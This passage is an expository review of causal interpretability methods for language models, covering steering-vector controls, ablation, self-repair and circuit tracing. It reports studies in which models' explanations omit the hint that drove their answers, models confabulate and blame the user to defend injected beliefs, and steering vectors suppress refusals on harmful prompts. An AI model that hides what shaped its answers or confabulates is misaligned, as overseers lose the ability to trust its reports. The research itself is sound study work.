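C is the cause, E is the effect, and the hat marks a value that the researcher set. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals log₂ n when there are n equally likely possibilities. The formula calculates how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. Calcott, who helped develop this measure, describes it as how much control we have over one variable by manipulating another.

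Suppose researchers inject nine concepts equally often. If the model always names the right one, the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's report is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If the model says "yes, I notice something" on every trial, whichever concept is injected, the mutual information is zero, despite a success rate of 100%. If the model names the right concept on 20% of trials and otherwise says "nothing", the mutual information is 0.2 × 3.17, or about 0.63 bits. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the effect is specific to the injected concept.

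The result also depends on how often the cause takes each value. If a model perfectly distinguishes two injected concepts, the mutual information is 1 bit when researchers inject them equally often, but only 0.47 bits when they inject one 90% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined until one chooses a probability for each value of the cause.

The choice can reverse a comparison between two causes. The fruit fly gene DSCAM can give rise to 38,016 different proteins, depending on which pieces of its RNA copy the cell joins together (splicing). *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (Weber, 2016) discusses how Griffiths and colleagues scored this case. Among the neurons of one fly's brain, splicing gets 15.2 bits and DNA gets zero, because the DNA is the same in every cell. Weber thinks a score based on actual variation depends too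 much on the population chosen.

Counting every conceivable value of the cause creates a different problem, which Weber (2017) illustrates with protein synthesis in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*. Cells build proteins by reading messenger RNA, and transfer RNA molecules match each three-letter word of the message to an amino acid. Changing the message changes the protein. But swapping the transfer RNA molecules, if necessary after every step, could also produce almost any protein from the same message. Counting these swaps would make transfer RNA as specific a cause as messenger RNA, although biologists regard it as part of the machinery that reads the message.

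Weber's solution counts only biologically normal interventions, meaning changes that natural processes could also cause and that leave the rest of the organism working. Steering needs a similar restriction, because researchers can make a network output almost any word by adding a suitable vector just before the final step. Such vectors would have nearly perfect specificity even if the network never used the concepts those words express for anything else.

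### Nine concepts in one model

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues measured how far a model's answers depended on which of nine concepts they had injected. They added a concept's vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed a prewritten opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model which concept, if any, they had injected. The text contained no clue to the concept, but the injection could still affect the answer because a transformer stores some of its computations at earlier tokens and its attention heads use them at later ones.

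The model had to choose by number from a list of the nine concepts and "no injection", and the order of the list changed between trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 62 instead of using the model's final output. The mutual information was usually highest at that layer and fell sharply in the last two layers. They left "no injection" out of the mutual information calculation.

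The mutual information was 0.61 bits when the prompt described the injection. It rose to 1.05 bits when the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of a paper on models that notice injected concepts. The highest value across 24 prompts was 1.66 bits, about half the possible maximum of 3.17.

The results for individual concepts were very uneven. These are the figures for the prompt that gave 1.05 bits:

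| Concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability across all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The probability of the right answer averages about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. But "programming" and "truth" account for three quarters of all the answers, and injecting death made "death" less likely than usual. A score of 1.05 bits is about what a model would get if it sorted the concepts perfectly into two equal groups but couldn't distinguish the concepts within each group.

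Mutual information also doesn't measure whether answers are right. If the model answered "fear" whenever researchers injected death, and "death" whenever they injected fear, the score would be as high as if it got both right. Any consistent difference between the vectors, including a difference in length, could raise the score. The table is better evidence that the effect depends on what the vectors represent, because the model chose several concepts, such as love and fear, far more often when researchers injected them.

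The nine-concept result rules out several simple explanations. Neither random disturbance nor a general bias towards "yes" would make the answers depend on the concept. A vector could not succeed just by promoting its own word, because the answer was a number whose meaning changed with the order of the list. An internal alarm that signalled only that something was unusual could not pick out programming. The rise from 0.61 to 1.05 bits means that the extra text gave the vectors more control over the answer, without indicating any of the nine concepts, and did not just make the model more likely to report an injection.

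However, the injected concept may persist in the stored activations and make the model more likely to choose the matching item on the list, as an earlier mention of love might. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim only that the model can report which concept they injected, not that it monitors its own states. They also don't know whether noticing an injection and identifying the concept rely on the same mechanism. Prompts that improved one tended to improve the other in this model, with a correlation of 0.68, but the correlations in two larger models were 0.23 and 0.19, neither statistically significant.

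### Controls that remove the concept

Comparing a model's behavior with and without a vector shows whether the vector has any effect. To find out whether the effect depends on the concept the vector represents, researchers need matched controls that remove the concept but keep as much of the rest of the intervention as possible. Each control in the table tests a different explanation for the effect.

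| Control | Explanation if it works as well as the real vector |
|---|---|
| No vector | The behaviour occurs anyway |
| Random vector of equal size | Any push of that size produces it |
| Vector for another concept | Any concept produces it |
| Vector fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure produces it without the concept |

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random ones of the same length. Across 16 versions of the prompt, the random vectors raised the probability that the model reported an injection by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. In one version the random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, but the concept vectors raised it by 45.1.

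A random vector is often a weak control, because activations have thousands of dimensions and most random directions have little to do with anything the network uses. A stricter control draws the random vector mainly from directions in which ordinary activations vary.

To make a scrambled-label vector, researchers shuffle the labels on their positive and negative examples, build a vector by the usual procedure, and scale it to the real vector's length. It comes from the same data and calculation as the real vector, but the labels no longer carry information. It is best to make several, because any one of them may happen to point partly in the real vector's direction.

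Suppose a behaviour appears on 2% of trials without a vector, 4% with a random vector, 9% with a vector for another concept, 14% with a scrambled-label vector and 20% with the real vector. The real vector's effect is 18 percentage points, but only 6 depend on the labels. Researchers who compared the real vector only with no vector or a random one would greatly overestimate how much the concept mattered.

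Even a vector that beats all four controls may not work through the concept it is named after. The shop's "urgency" vector also contained information about refund requests, which could let it beat all four. Scrambling the labels would produce a vector that separates urgent messages from calm ones no better than chance, but it would also break the link between the urgency labels and refund requests. To isolate urgency, the engineers would have to build the vector from urgent and calm messages that asked for refunds equally often.

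### A direction that failed the scrambled-label test

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used these controls to study whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint, a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen it, they cited the hint in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. The computation that produces an explanation might still use the hint even when the explanation doesn't mention it.

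Eftekharizadeh measured how interventions changed the probabilities for the first token of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the change produced by rewriting the hint to name a different wrong option. The answer the model had to explain stayed the same throughout.

Eftekharizadeh tried to find a small set of components that carried the hint's effect, but the result was inconclusive. The best set had 1.85 times the effect of a random set of similar components, below the required ratio of 2, and the measurements were also too noisy.

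Another method copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This had an effect of 0.194, but copying activations from a run with a different hint had an effect of 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on which option the hint named. The copying had put activations from the hint at the positions of unrelated words. With the positions aligned, the difference in effect between the two hints was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

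In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction for each pair of options to the differences between activations under the two hints. These directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences on new questions. The interventions either removed the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with its value under the other hint. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the directions fitted best, regardless of the interventions' effects there.

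To pass, the effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The control's effect also had to stay within 0.1 of zero, which it always did. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before looking at the test questions and later applied them to a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | Effect of removing the component | Effect of replacing it | Outcome |
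|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Detectable but negligible effect of replacement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Passed on replacement |

The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the hint. In all three repetitions, it clearly exceeded the effect of a random direction matched to the natural variation in activations, which many researchers would have counted as a success. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

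Eftekharizadeh checked whether removing the scrambled direction had simply changed the activations more. Directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, because removing a direction changes an activation by however far the activation extends along it. If an activation is (5, 1), setting the first number to zero changes it by 5, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit along the scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the edit along the real one, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

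The test doesn't show that the explanation ignores the hint. The real direction had a larger effect than the scrambled one, and the difference was statistically clear in two of the three repetitions. The scrambled direction was also a mixture of the same recorded differences between hints, so it may have kept some information about the hints. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment failed to show that the explanation uses the hint.

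Llama-3.2-1B passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component. The scrambled direction reproduced 16% to 23% of the real direction's effect, and the random direction 1% to 4%. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled one and twelve times as large as those along the random one. If the effects of such small edits are proportional to their size, scrambled edits as large as the real ones would have roughly 40% to 65% of the real direction's effect, and the model would probably fail.

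Even if the edits had been of equal size, passing the test would have had two possible explanations, because rewriting the hint changes both which option it names and whether it agrees with the answer the model is explaining. The practical importance of all these effects is also doubtful, since about 99% of the comparisons of full written explanations in Llama-3.2-3B showed no change.

### Side effects

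A vector can have a specific effect and still change behaviour unrelated to its concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this by asking yes-or-no questions on other topics after an injection. When the prompt explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, injection raised the probability of reporting an injected thought from 0.8% to 39.9%. Across the different texts they added to the prompt, answers to easy factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, and answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 points. But answers to questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. With some of the texts, answers to these questions moved more than answers about injected thoughts.

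The easy questions are a weak control, because even a large change in log-odds barely changes a probability that starts very close to 0% or 100%. The debatable questions are more informative because they started near 50%. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of about 4.4 in log-odds, which would take a probability from 50% to almost 99%. The 8-point shift on the debatable questions therefore suggests a much weaker effect, unless shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

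The questions about snakes and similar topics are harder to dismiss. Injection may make the model less confident in its answers to any already difficult question, and this could also produce some of the reports of injected thoughts. That wouldn't explain how the model picks out programming or truth from a list, but it could explain part of the increase in "yes" answers. Researchers could estimate how much by using control questions that have about the same probability of "yes" before injection as the question about injection, and comparing the changes in log-odds.

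## When an intervention changes little or nothing

In the invented example, the shop's engineers ablated the five attention heads they suspected, but the steered chatbot still offered a human agent just as often. This was evidence against the heads' involvement only because no other part of the network had compensated for their loss. Researchers studying real networks have to check for such compensation.

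A failed intervention is also weaker evidence than a successful one, which can establish by itself that a variable is a cause in Woodward's sense. A single failure shows only that the intervention had no effect large enough to notice in those circumstances.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and parts A and B can each supply the right one. Let a be 1 while A works and 0 once a researcher removes it, and let b do the same for B. The log-odds of the right name are

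log-odds = 3 × (a + b − ab)

| Parts removed | Log-odds | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 95% |
| A | 3 | 95% |
| B | 3 | 95% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% |

Removing either part alone does not affect the model's accuracy, but removing both reduces it to chance. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Smaller changes would not tell the researcher more, because the log-odds change with b at a rate of 3 × (1 − a), which is zero while A works. A is still a cause in Woodward's sense, because removing it changes the answer in a network that lacks B.

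Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a network of this kind to prove that testing one part at a time can't distinguish a perfect backup from a part that does nothing. They instead take two measurements of the effect of removing each part, one with A present and one with A already removed. The effect of removing B rises from 0 to 3, while the effect of removing an irrelevant part stays at 0.

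Gong and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found three attention heads that copy the name to the output, and eight backup heads. Removing the three heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been keeping the preference higher.

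Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure dropped to about 40% when they first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker, since in 12 further tests on four kinds of attention head, the method's scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head made.

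### Parts that make up for a loss

The researchers who first described the backup heads suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

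After the ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which had been suppressing the model's favoured answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Compensation explained the most variance, 92%, at layer 23 of 32.

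In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured how much each head directly added to the correct token's logit and how far the logit fell when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the logit.

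Some of this repair comes simply from the rescaling at the end of the network. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever is left, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimated that the rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warned against treating the figure as precise.

If a network completely repairs the loss of a head with a large direct effect, the head can be treated as irrelevant for predicting the effect of deleting it. But it still matters for explaining how the network ordinarily produces its answer, because the intact head supplies part of that answer.

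### Paths that cancel

A cause can also have two effects that offset each other. Contraceptive pills can raise the risk of blood clots directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were equal in size, a trial would show no overall difference. Comparing users with non-users among women who could not become pregnant would reveal the direct effect.

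Rushing and Nanda describe the same arrangement in a network. An early part adds x to a logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Removing the early part eliminates both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. If the later part had subtracted all of x, removing the early part would not have changed the logit. If the later part is held at its original output while the early part is removed, the logit falls by the full x.

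The later part has stopped opposing the lost function. Nothing has taken that function over, though the result looks like the work of a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works through this loss of opposition, whereas Rushing and Nanda doubted that it has a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons, they moved them in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If λ is 1 at the original value and −1 at the opposite one, they propose that a later component's contribution to the right verdict is

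contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. With own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1.5 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 2.5 at the end. A researcher who saw only the first and last values might think that a dormant backup had switched on, although the component followed the same linear rule throughout.

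Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope distinguishable from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well. But these results come from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling. That needn't contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does. A negative slope also doesn't show that a component originally opposed the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small, for example, were already helping slightly before anyone removed the main heads.

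Deleting a neuron by setting it to zero can change its value more than changing the input would. If the neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, setting it to zero on the true statement moves it twice as far as switching to the false one would. Setting it to its average of 3 moves it by only 1, so researchers using these two methods may record quite different amounts of repair.

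### Recovery in mid-answer

Models can also recover from steering. When McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength for each vector, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted its off-topic answer and improved on it in 3.8% of steered responses, even though the vector was still active. Four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Scoring only the end of these replies would have underestimated the vector's effect at the beginning.

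The off-topic text can prompt the restart, but it is less clear what keeps the model on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of steered continuations from 447 recoveries. The average was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 for the model's own text after its correction. They conclude that recent on-topic words explain about half of the improvement. The comparison probably favors the model's own text, because a response counted as a recovery only if its second attempt scored higher than its first.

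Twenty-six features from a sparse autoencoder responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero cut successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity resulted in a rate of about 4.2%. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to recovery. The remaining recoveries could have come from other parts of the network that were always involved or from parts that compensated for the loss, and this experiment doesn't show which.

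### A manipulation that misses

An intervention may fail because it never reaches the variable that matters, or reaches it in a form the network can't use. That may be why Wang and colleagues' emotion vectors failed at the layer where probes worked best. Experiments that changed how a model interpreted the request it was given are a more dramatic example.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, asked models for a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone, while injecting a vector for another, such as a quark. Ordinary steering failed at every layer and strength tested. The model either kept to the requested topic or, when the steering was strong enough to change it, broke down into repetition. Adding the vector at many layers at once didn't help.

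Ou succeeded with another method, recording the internal state that a model forms as it prepares to write about the other topic, then adding the part of that state specific to the topic while the model read the request. When asked to repeat the request, six models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models that reliably finished their haikus, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic. When a written warning named the real topic, fewer than 5% of answers returned to that topic alone, and some models explained the discrepancy by supposing that the user had made a mistake.

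Ou couldn't change what these models take their request to be with ordinary steering, but another way of adding vectors worked. If Ou had tried only ordinary steering, the natural conclusion would have been that adding vectors can't change it. The failed search covered only three layers and four strengths on two pairs of topics, and then four of those settings on all eight pairs. The two methods also differ in how they build the vector, where they add it and when, so we don't know which difference mattered. A failed search is evidence against the settings it covered, but much weaker evidence against other ways of changing the same variable.

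Ou's study also includes an ablation whose effect depends on the network's state. Blocking the model's attention to the real topic made it lose that topic on every ordinary run, while blocking an equal amount of attention to random tokens did no harm. When the other topic was injected, the same block changed nothing, and the model still wrote about the injected topic every time. A researcher who had tested only the injected runs would have concluded that this attention had no role in the task.

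### What would support a negative claim

A negative result is more informative if the same procedure can detect a known effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a measurement that failed this check. It was meant to test whether a direction lay within the part of a model's activations that represents moral concepts. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but random directions could score as high as 0.557. A low score therefore couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

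A known effect used to check an experiment should resemble the effect in question. Eftekharizadeh's edits almost never changed a model's written explanations. To confirm that the intervention was working, Eftekharizadeh made a deliberately large edit, which did change the text. This shows that the software was altering the model, but not that a small effect would show up in the text. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the unchanged text as a limit of the measure rather than as evidence of no effect.

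Researchers also need to repeat an intervention enough times to detect a rare effect. If the true recovery rate is 3.8%, someone who steers Llama-3.3-70B 20 times has a 46% chance of seeing no recovery. Medicine has a long history of studies too small to detect real effects reliably. According to *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a 1978 review of 71 "negative" trials found that only 6% had at least a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement.

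Even a large experiment can't establish an effect of exactly zero. An equivalence test asks instead whether the effect is smaller than some margin that the researchers chose beforehand. In the standard version with a 5% chance of error, the whole 90% confidence interval must fit inside the margin. If they decide that a change of less than 5 percentage points is negligible, the possible results include these:

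| 90% interval for the effect, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | Any effect is negligible |
| 1 to 4 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| −4 to 12 | Inconclusive |
| 6 to 14 | There is an effect, and it is not negligible |

A conventional significance test would lump the first and third rows together as "no significant effect", although only the first supports a negative claim.

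The number of observations matters as much for a null result as for a success rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a "bounded absence" of any effect larger than 0.4 standard deviations, using a design that could detect effects as small as 0.335. But its 195 test items came from 75 prompts. If each prompt counts as one observation, the smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.54, which is larger than the 0.4 bound. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion holds only if the items are counted separately.

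*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from unaltered runs. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the answers distinguished the two conditions 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. A model trained to report such changes performed almost perfectly on the same task, and simple probes could detect the changes in the activations of models without that training.

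This is good evidence that the yes-or-no answers carried almost no information about these interventions, but weaker evidence about the models' internal processes. One model gave the same answer on every trial, which guarantees a score of exactly 50% regardless of how the intervention affected it internally. Its stated confidence was lower after real interventions and distinguished them from sham runs 64.7% of the time. Ferrara therefore limits the negative conclusion to the yes-or-no answers.

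### Whether absence can ever be shown

Each of these explanations predicts something that researchers can look for. Without such checks, they could blame every failure on a hidden backup, and no experiment could count against a proposed mechanism.

| Explanation for the missing effect | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing the parts together does more damage than the separate removals add up to |
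| Compensation | Later parts respond to the removal, and holding them at their original outputs exposes the loss |
| Cancellation | Blocking one path reveals the effect of the other |
| A missed variable | A different way of changing the variable has an effect |

Someone who defends a proposed mechanism after an intervention changes little or nothing should say which explanation applies and, where possible, which parts of the network are involved. If the result predicted by that explanation doesn't appear, the defence fails. Appealing only to an unspecified backup gives no reason to believe in the mechanism, since the same appeal would protect any proposal.

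Researchers can't test every combination of parts. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two measurements for each candidate, plus two shared ones, but it must start from a part researchers already suspect. In the example with two names, A looks as irrelevant as B, so removing parts one at a time would not reveal a starting point. The three main heads in GPT-2 Small were easier to find because they write the name directly into the output.

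A negative claim therefore has to state what kind of mechanism it excludes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for how models represent whether something is alive. After removing the circuit it found, the study repeated the search on the rest of each network and found almost nothing in any of the four models. This makes a strong, compact backup circuit unlikely. According to the study, a backup could still be spread over many more connections, or appear with different data or a different measure of success.

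A claim that no mechanism exists is much harder to support than a claim that a particular set of parts isn't responsible. With compensation ruled out, the shop's engineers could reject their five attention heads as the source of the chatbot's offers without knowing the real source.

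## From a causal effect to the mechanism that carries it

Suppose a steering vector changes how often a behaviour occurs, the change depends on the concept the vector represents, and the result holds on new prompts. Researchers then know that the vector has an effect, much as doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain before they knew how. To claim a mechanism, researchers also have to find the parts of the network that carry the effect to the output. They must show that the effect depends on those parts, that the parts are enough to produce it, and that the network uses them on ordinary inputs.

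### Total, direct and indirect effects

The shop's "urgency" vector raised the rate of offers from 3% to 27%, and the offers depended on the feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 21. To find out how much of the effect passes through those parts, the engineers could control them separately from the rest of the network. They could steer the chatbot while holding the parts at their unsteered values, or leave the chatbot unsteered and give the parts their steered values. Suppose they get these results:

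| Rest of the network | Feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 21 | Rate of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 3% |
| Steered | Unsteered | 5% |
| Unsteered | Steered | 21% |
| Steered | Steered | 27% |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define three effects that the engineers can calculate from this table:

- The total effect is the change when the vector acts on everything, which is 27 − 3 = 24 percentage points.
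- The direct effect is the change when the vector acts on everything except the mediator, which is 5 − 3 = 2 points.
- The indirect effect is the change when only the mediator takes its steered value, which is 21 − 3 = 18 points.

A "direct" effect bypasses this mediator but may still pass through many other parts of the network. The direct and indirect effects add up to 20 points, and the remaining 4 appear only when the vector acts by both routes at once. This remainder depends on the scale. It is about −0.2 in log-odds, so the two routes seem to reinforce each other when the effect is measured in points but slightly weaken each other when it is measured in log-odds.

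The engineers would find an indirect effect of zero for the five attention heads in layer 22. At the other extreme, the whole residual stream just after the steering layer carries the entire effect of any vector, so finding that it carries this vector's effect explains nothing specific to this vector. A useful mediator has to be a small enough part of the network to describe.

### Whether the effect needs the parts, and whether they are enough

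A necessity test blocks the proposed parts and checks whether the effect disappears. In the table, holding the feed-forward parts at their unsteered values removes 22 of the 24 points. A sufficiency test lets the vector act only through the proposed parts, which produces an effect of 18 points.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. If two parts are redundant, each is sufficient but not necessary, while the reverse holds if the behaviour needs both. Researchers should therefore apply both tests to the whole proposed circuit as well as to its parts. Even a circuit that passes both may remain unexplained, because an ablation can establish that a network uses a concept but, as Geiger and colleagues note, not how.

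### A steering effect traced to its components

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, applied these tests to vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They used three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and compared steered and unsteered activations on the same text. For each connection between components, they estimated how much its steered value moved the model towards the next token it would choose under steering. They averaged these estimates over the response positions where steering changed the model's choice, which let them study behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

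They then built a circuit from the most important connections, steered the model, and set all other connections to their unsteered values. If m is the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one, the circuit's score is

faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m unsteered) / (m fully steered − m unsteered)

Between 8% and 11% of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough for a score of 85%. When the vector could act only through connections outside this circuit, the score was close to zero. Random circuits twice the size scored below 10%. This is good evidence that the selected connections carry the effect and that no backup elsewhere can replace them. But the circuits still contain about 900 connections in the Gemma model and 16,100 in the Qwen model, so we learn much more about where the effect travels than about what the network computes along the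 way.

In the Gemma and Llama models, Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of making the vector. One subtracted average activations, and the other two trained a vector on example responses. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet the circuits found with any two of them shared roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others.

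The shared connections make it less likely that each vector works through its own quirk. However, all three vectors acted at the same layer, and the same search procedure found all the circuits. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so the shared connections might carry the effect of almost any vector added at that layer.

Cheng and colleagues also separated an attention head's scores, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, from the information it copies from those tokens. Freezing all the attention scores at their unsteered values weakened steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the copied information weakened it by 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy, and very little by changing the attention scores. In the Gemma model, one head turned all three vectors into a signal that the logit lens translated as words similar to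 "forbidden". Removing the vector's direct input to the feed-forward parts weakened steering by 45%, so those parts matter too, but the paper did not examine what they do.

The researchers traced only responses that steering had successfully changed. When they steered away from refusal, the models still refused 15% to 20% of the harmful test prompts. The circuit helps explain how the vector works when it succeeds, but not why it fails on the other prompts. To look for the reason, researchers could trace the same connections in the failed cases and find where the effect fades.

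### Whether ordinary inputs use the same parts

The circuit that Cheng and colleagues found carries the difference between a steered run and an unsteered one. A model that refuses a harmful request without steering may rely on other connections. Geiger and colleagues explain why controlling a model through certain activations doesn't show that it uses them on ordinary inputs. If researchers can change an answer by swapping activations between ordinary inputs, they can control the model through those activations. But being able to control the model doesn't mean that swapping would change the answer, because steering can change a dormant activation that swapping would leave as it was.

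Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, started instead from pairs of ordinary prompts, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", each followed by the same question. They patched one attention head at a time from the verse run into the prose run and measured the head's indirect effect, which is how much more likely the model became to write its verse answer. Then they steered the heads with the largest indirect effects and compared the results with those from steering heads chosen at random or by probes.

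In Qwen-14B, adding a difference of averages to the heads chosen by patching succeeded 28% of the time for verse, averaged over many settings, compared with 17% for heads chosen by probes or at random. When the aim was to make the model less flattering about a user's poem, the rates were 78% for patching, 66% for probes and 64% for random heads. Heads that carry an ordinary instruction therefore tend to be good places to steer, as we would expect if steering acted through the same parts. In one exception, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues overwrote the heads' activations with an average instead of adding a vector, and the heads chosen by probes succeeded 45% of the time for verse, compared with 20% for those chosen by patching.

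A more direct test would be to find a circuit by steering, then patch its activations between two ordinary prompts that differ in the relevant concept. If the behaviour changes as it did under steering, the network has a route from the concept to the behaviour that works without a steering vector.

### Interactions that one-at-a-time patching misses

Researchers often measure each component's effect separately and assume that this effect stays the same when other components change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption.

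Suppose head A feeds head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Both are 0 on the original prompt, and B copies A unless a researcher sets B directly. Here are two possible mechanisms for the output y:

y = a + b

y = a + b + 2a(b − a)

If researchers patch only A, B copies it, so b − a is zero. If they patch only B, a stays at zero. The extra term is zero in both cases, so the two mechanisms give identical results no matter how many values the researchers try.

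| What the researcher sets | a | b | y without the extra term | y with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to 1, letting B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A to 1, holding B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Changing B from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the output under both mechanisms while A is at 0. Once A is at 1, the same change still adds 2 under the simpler mechanism but adds 6 under the other. Kadu and colleagues detect this with four runs:

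T = y(both changed) − y(A changed, B held) − y(B changed) + y(neither changed)

T is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the simpler mechanism and 5 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 4 for the other. The engineers would calculate the 4 leftover points in the chatbot example the same way.

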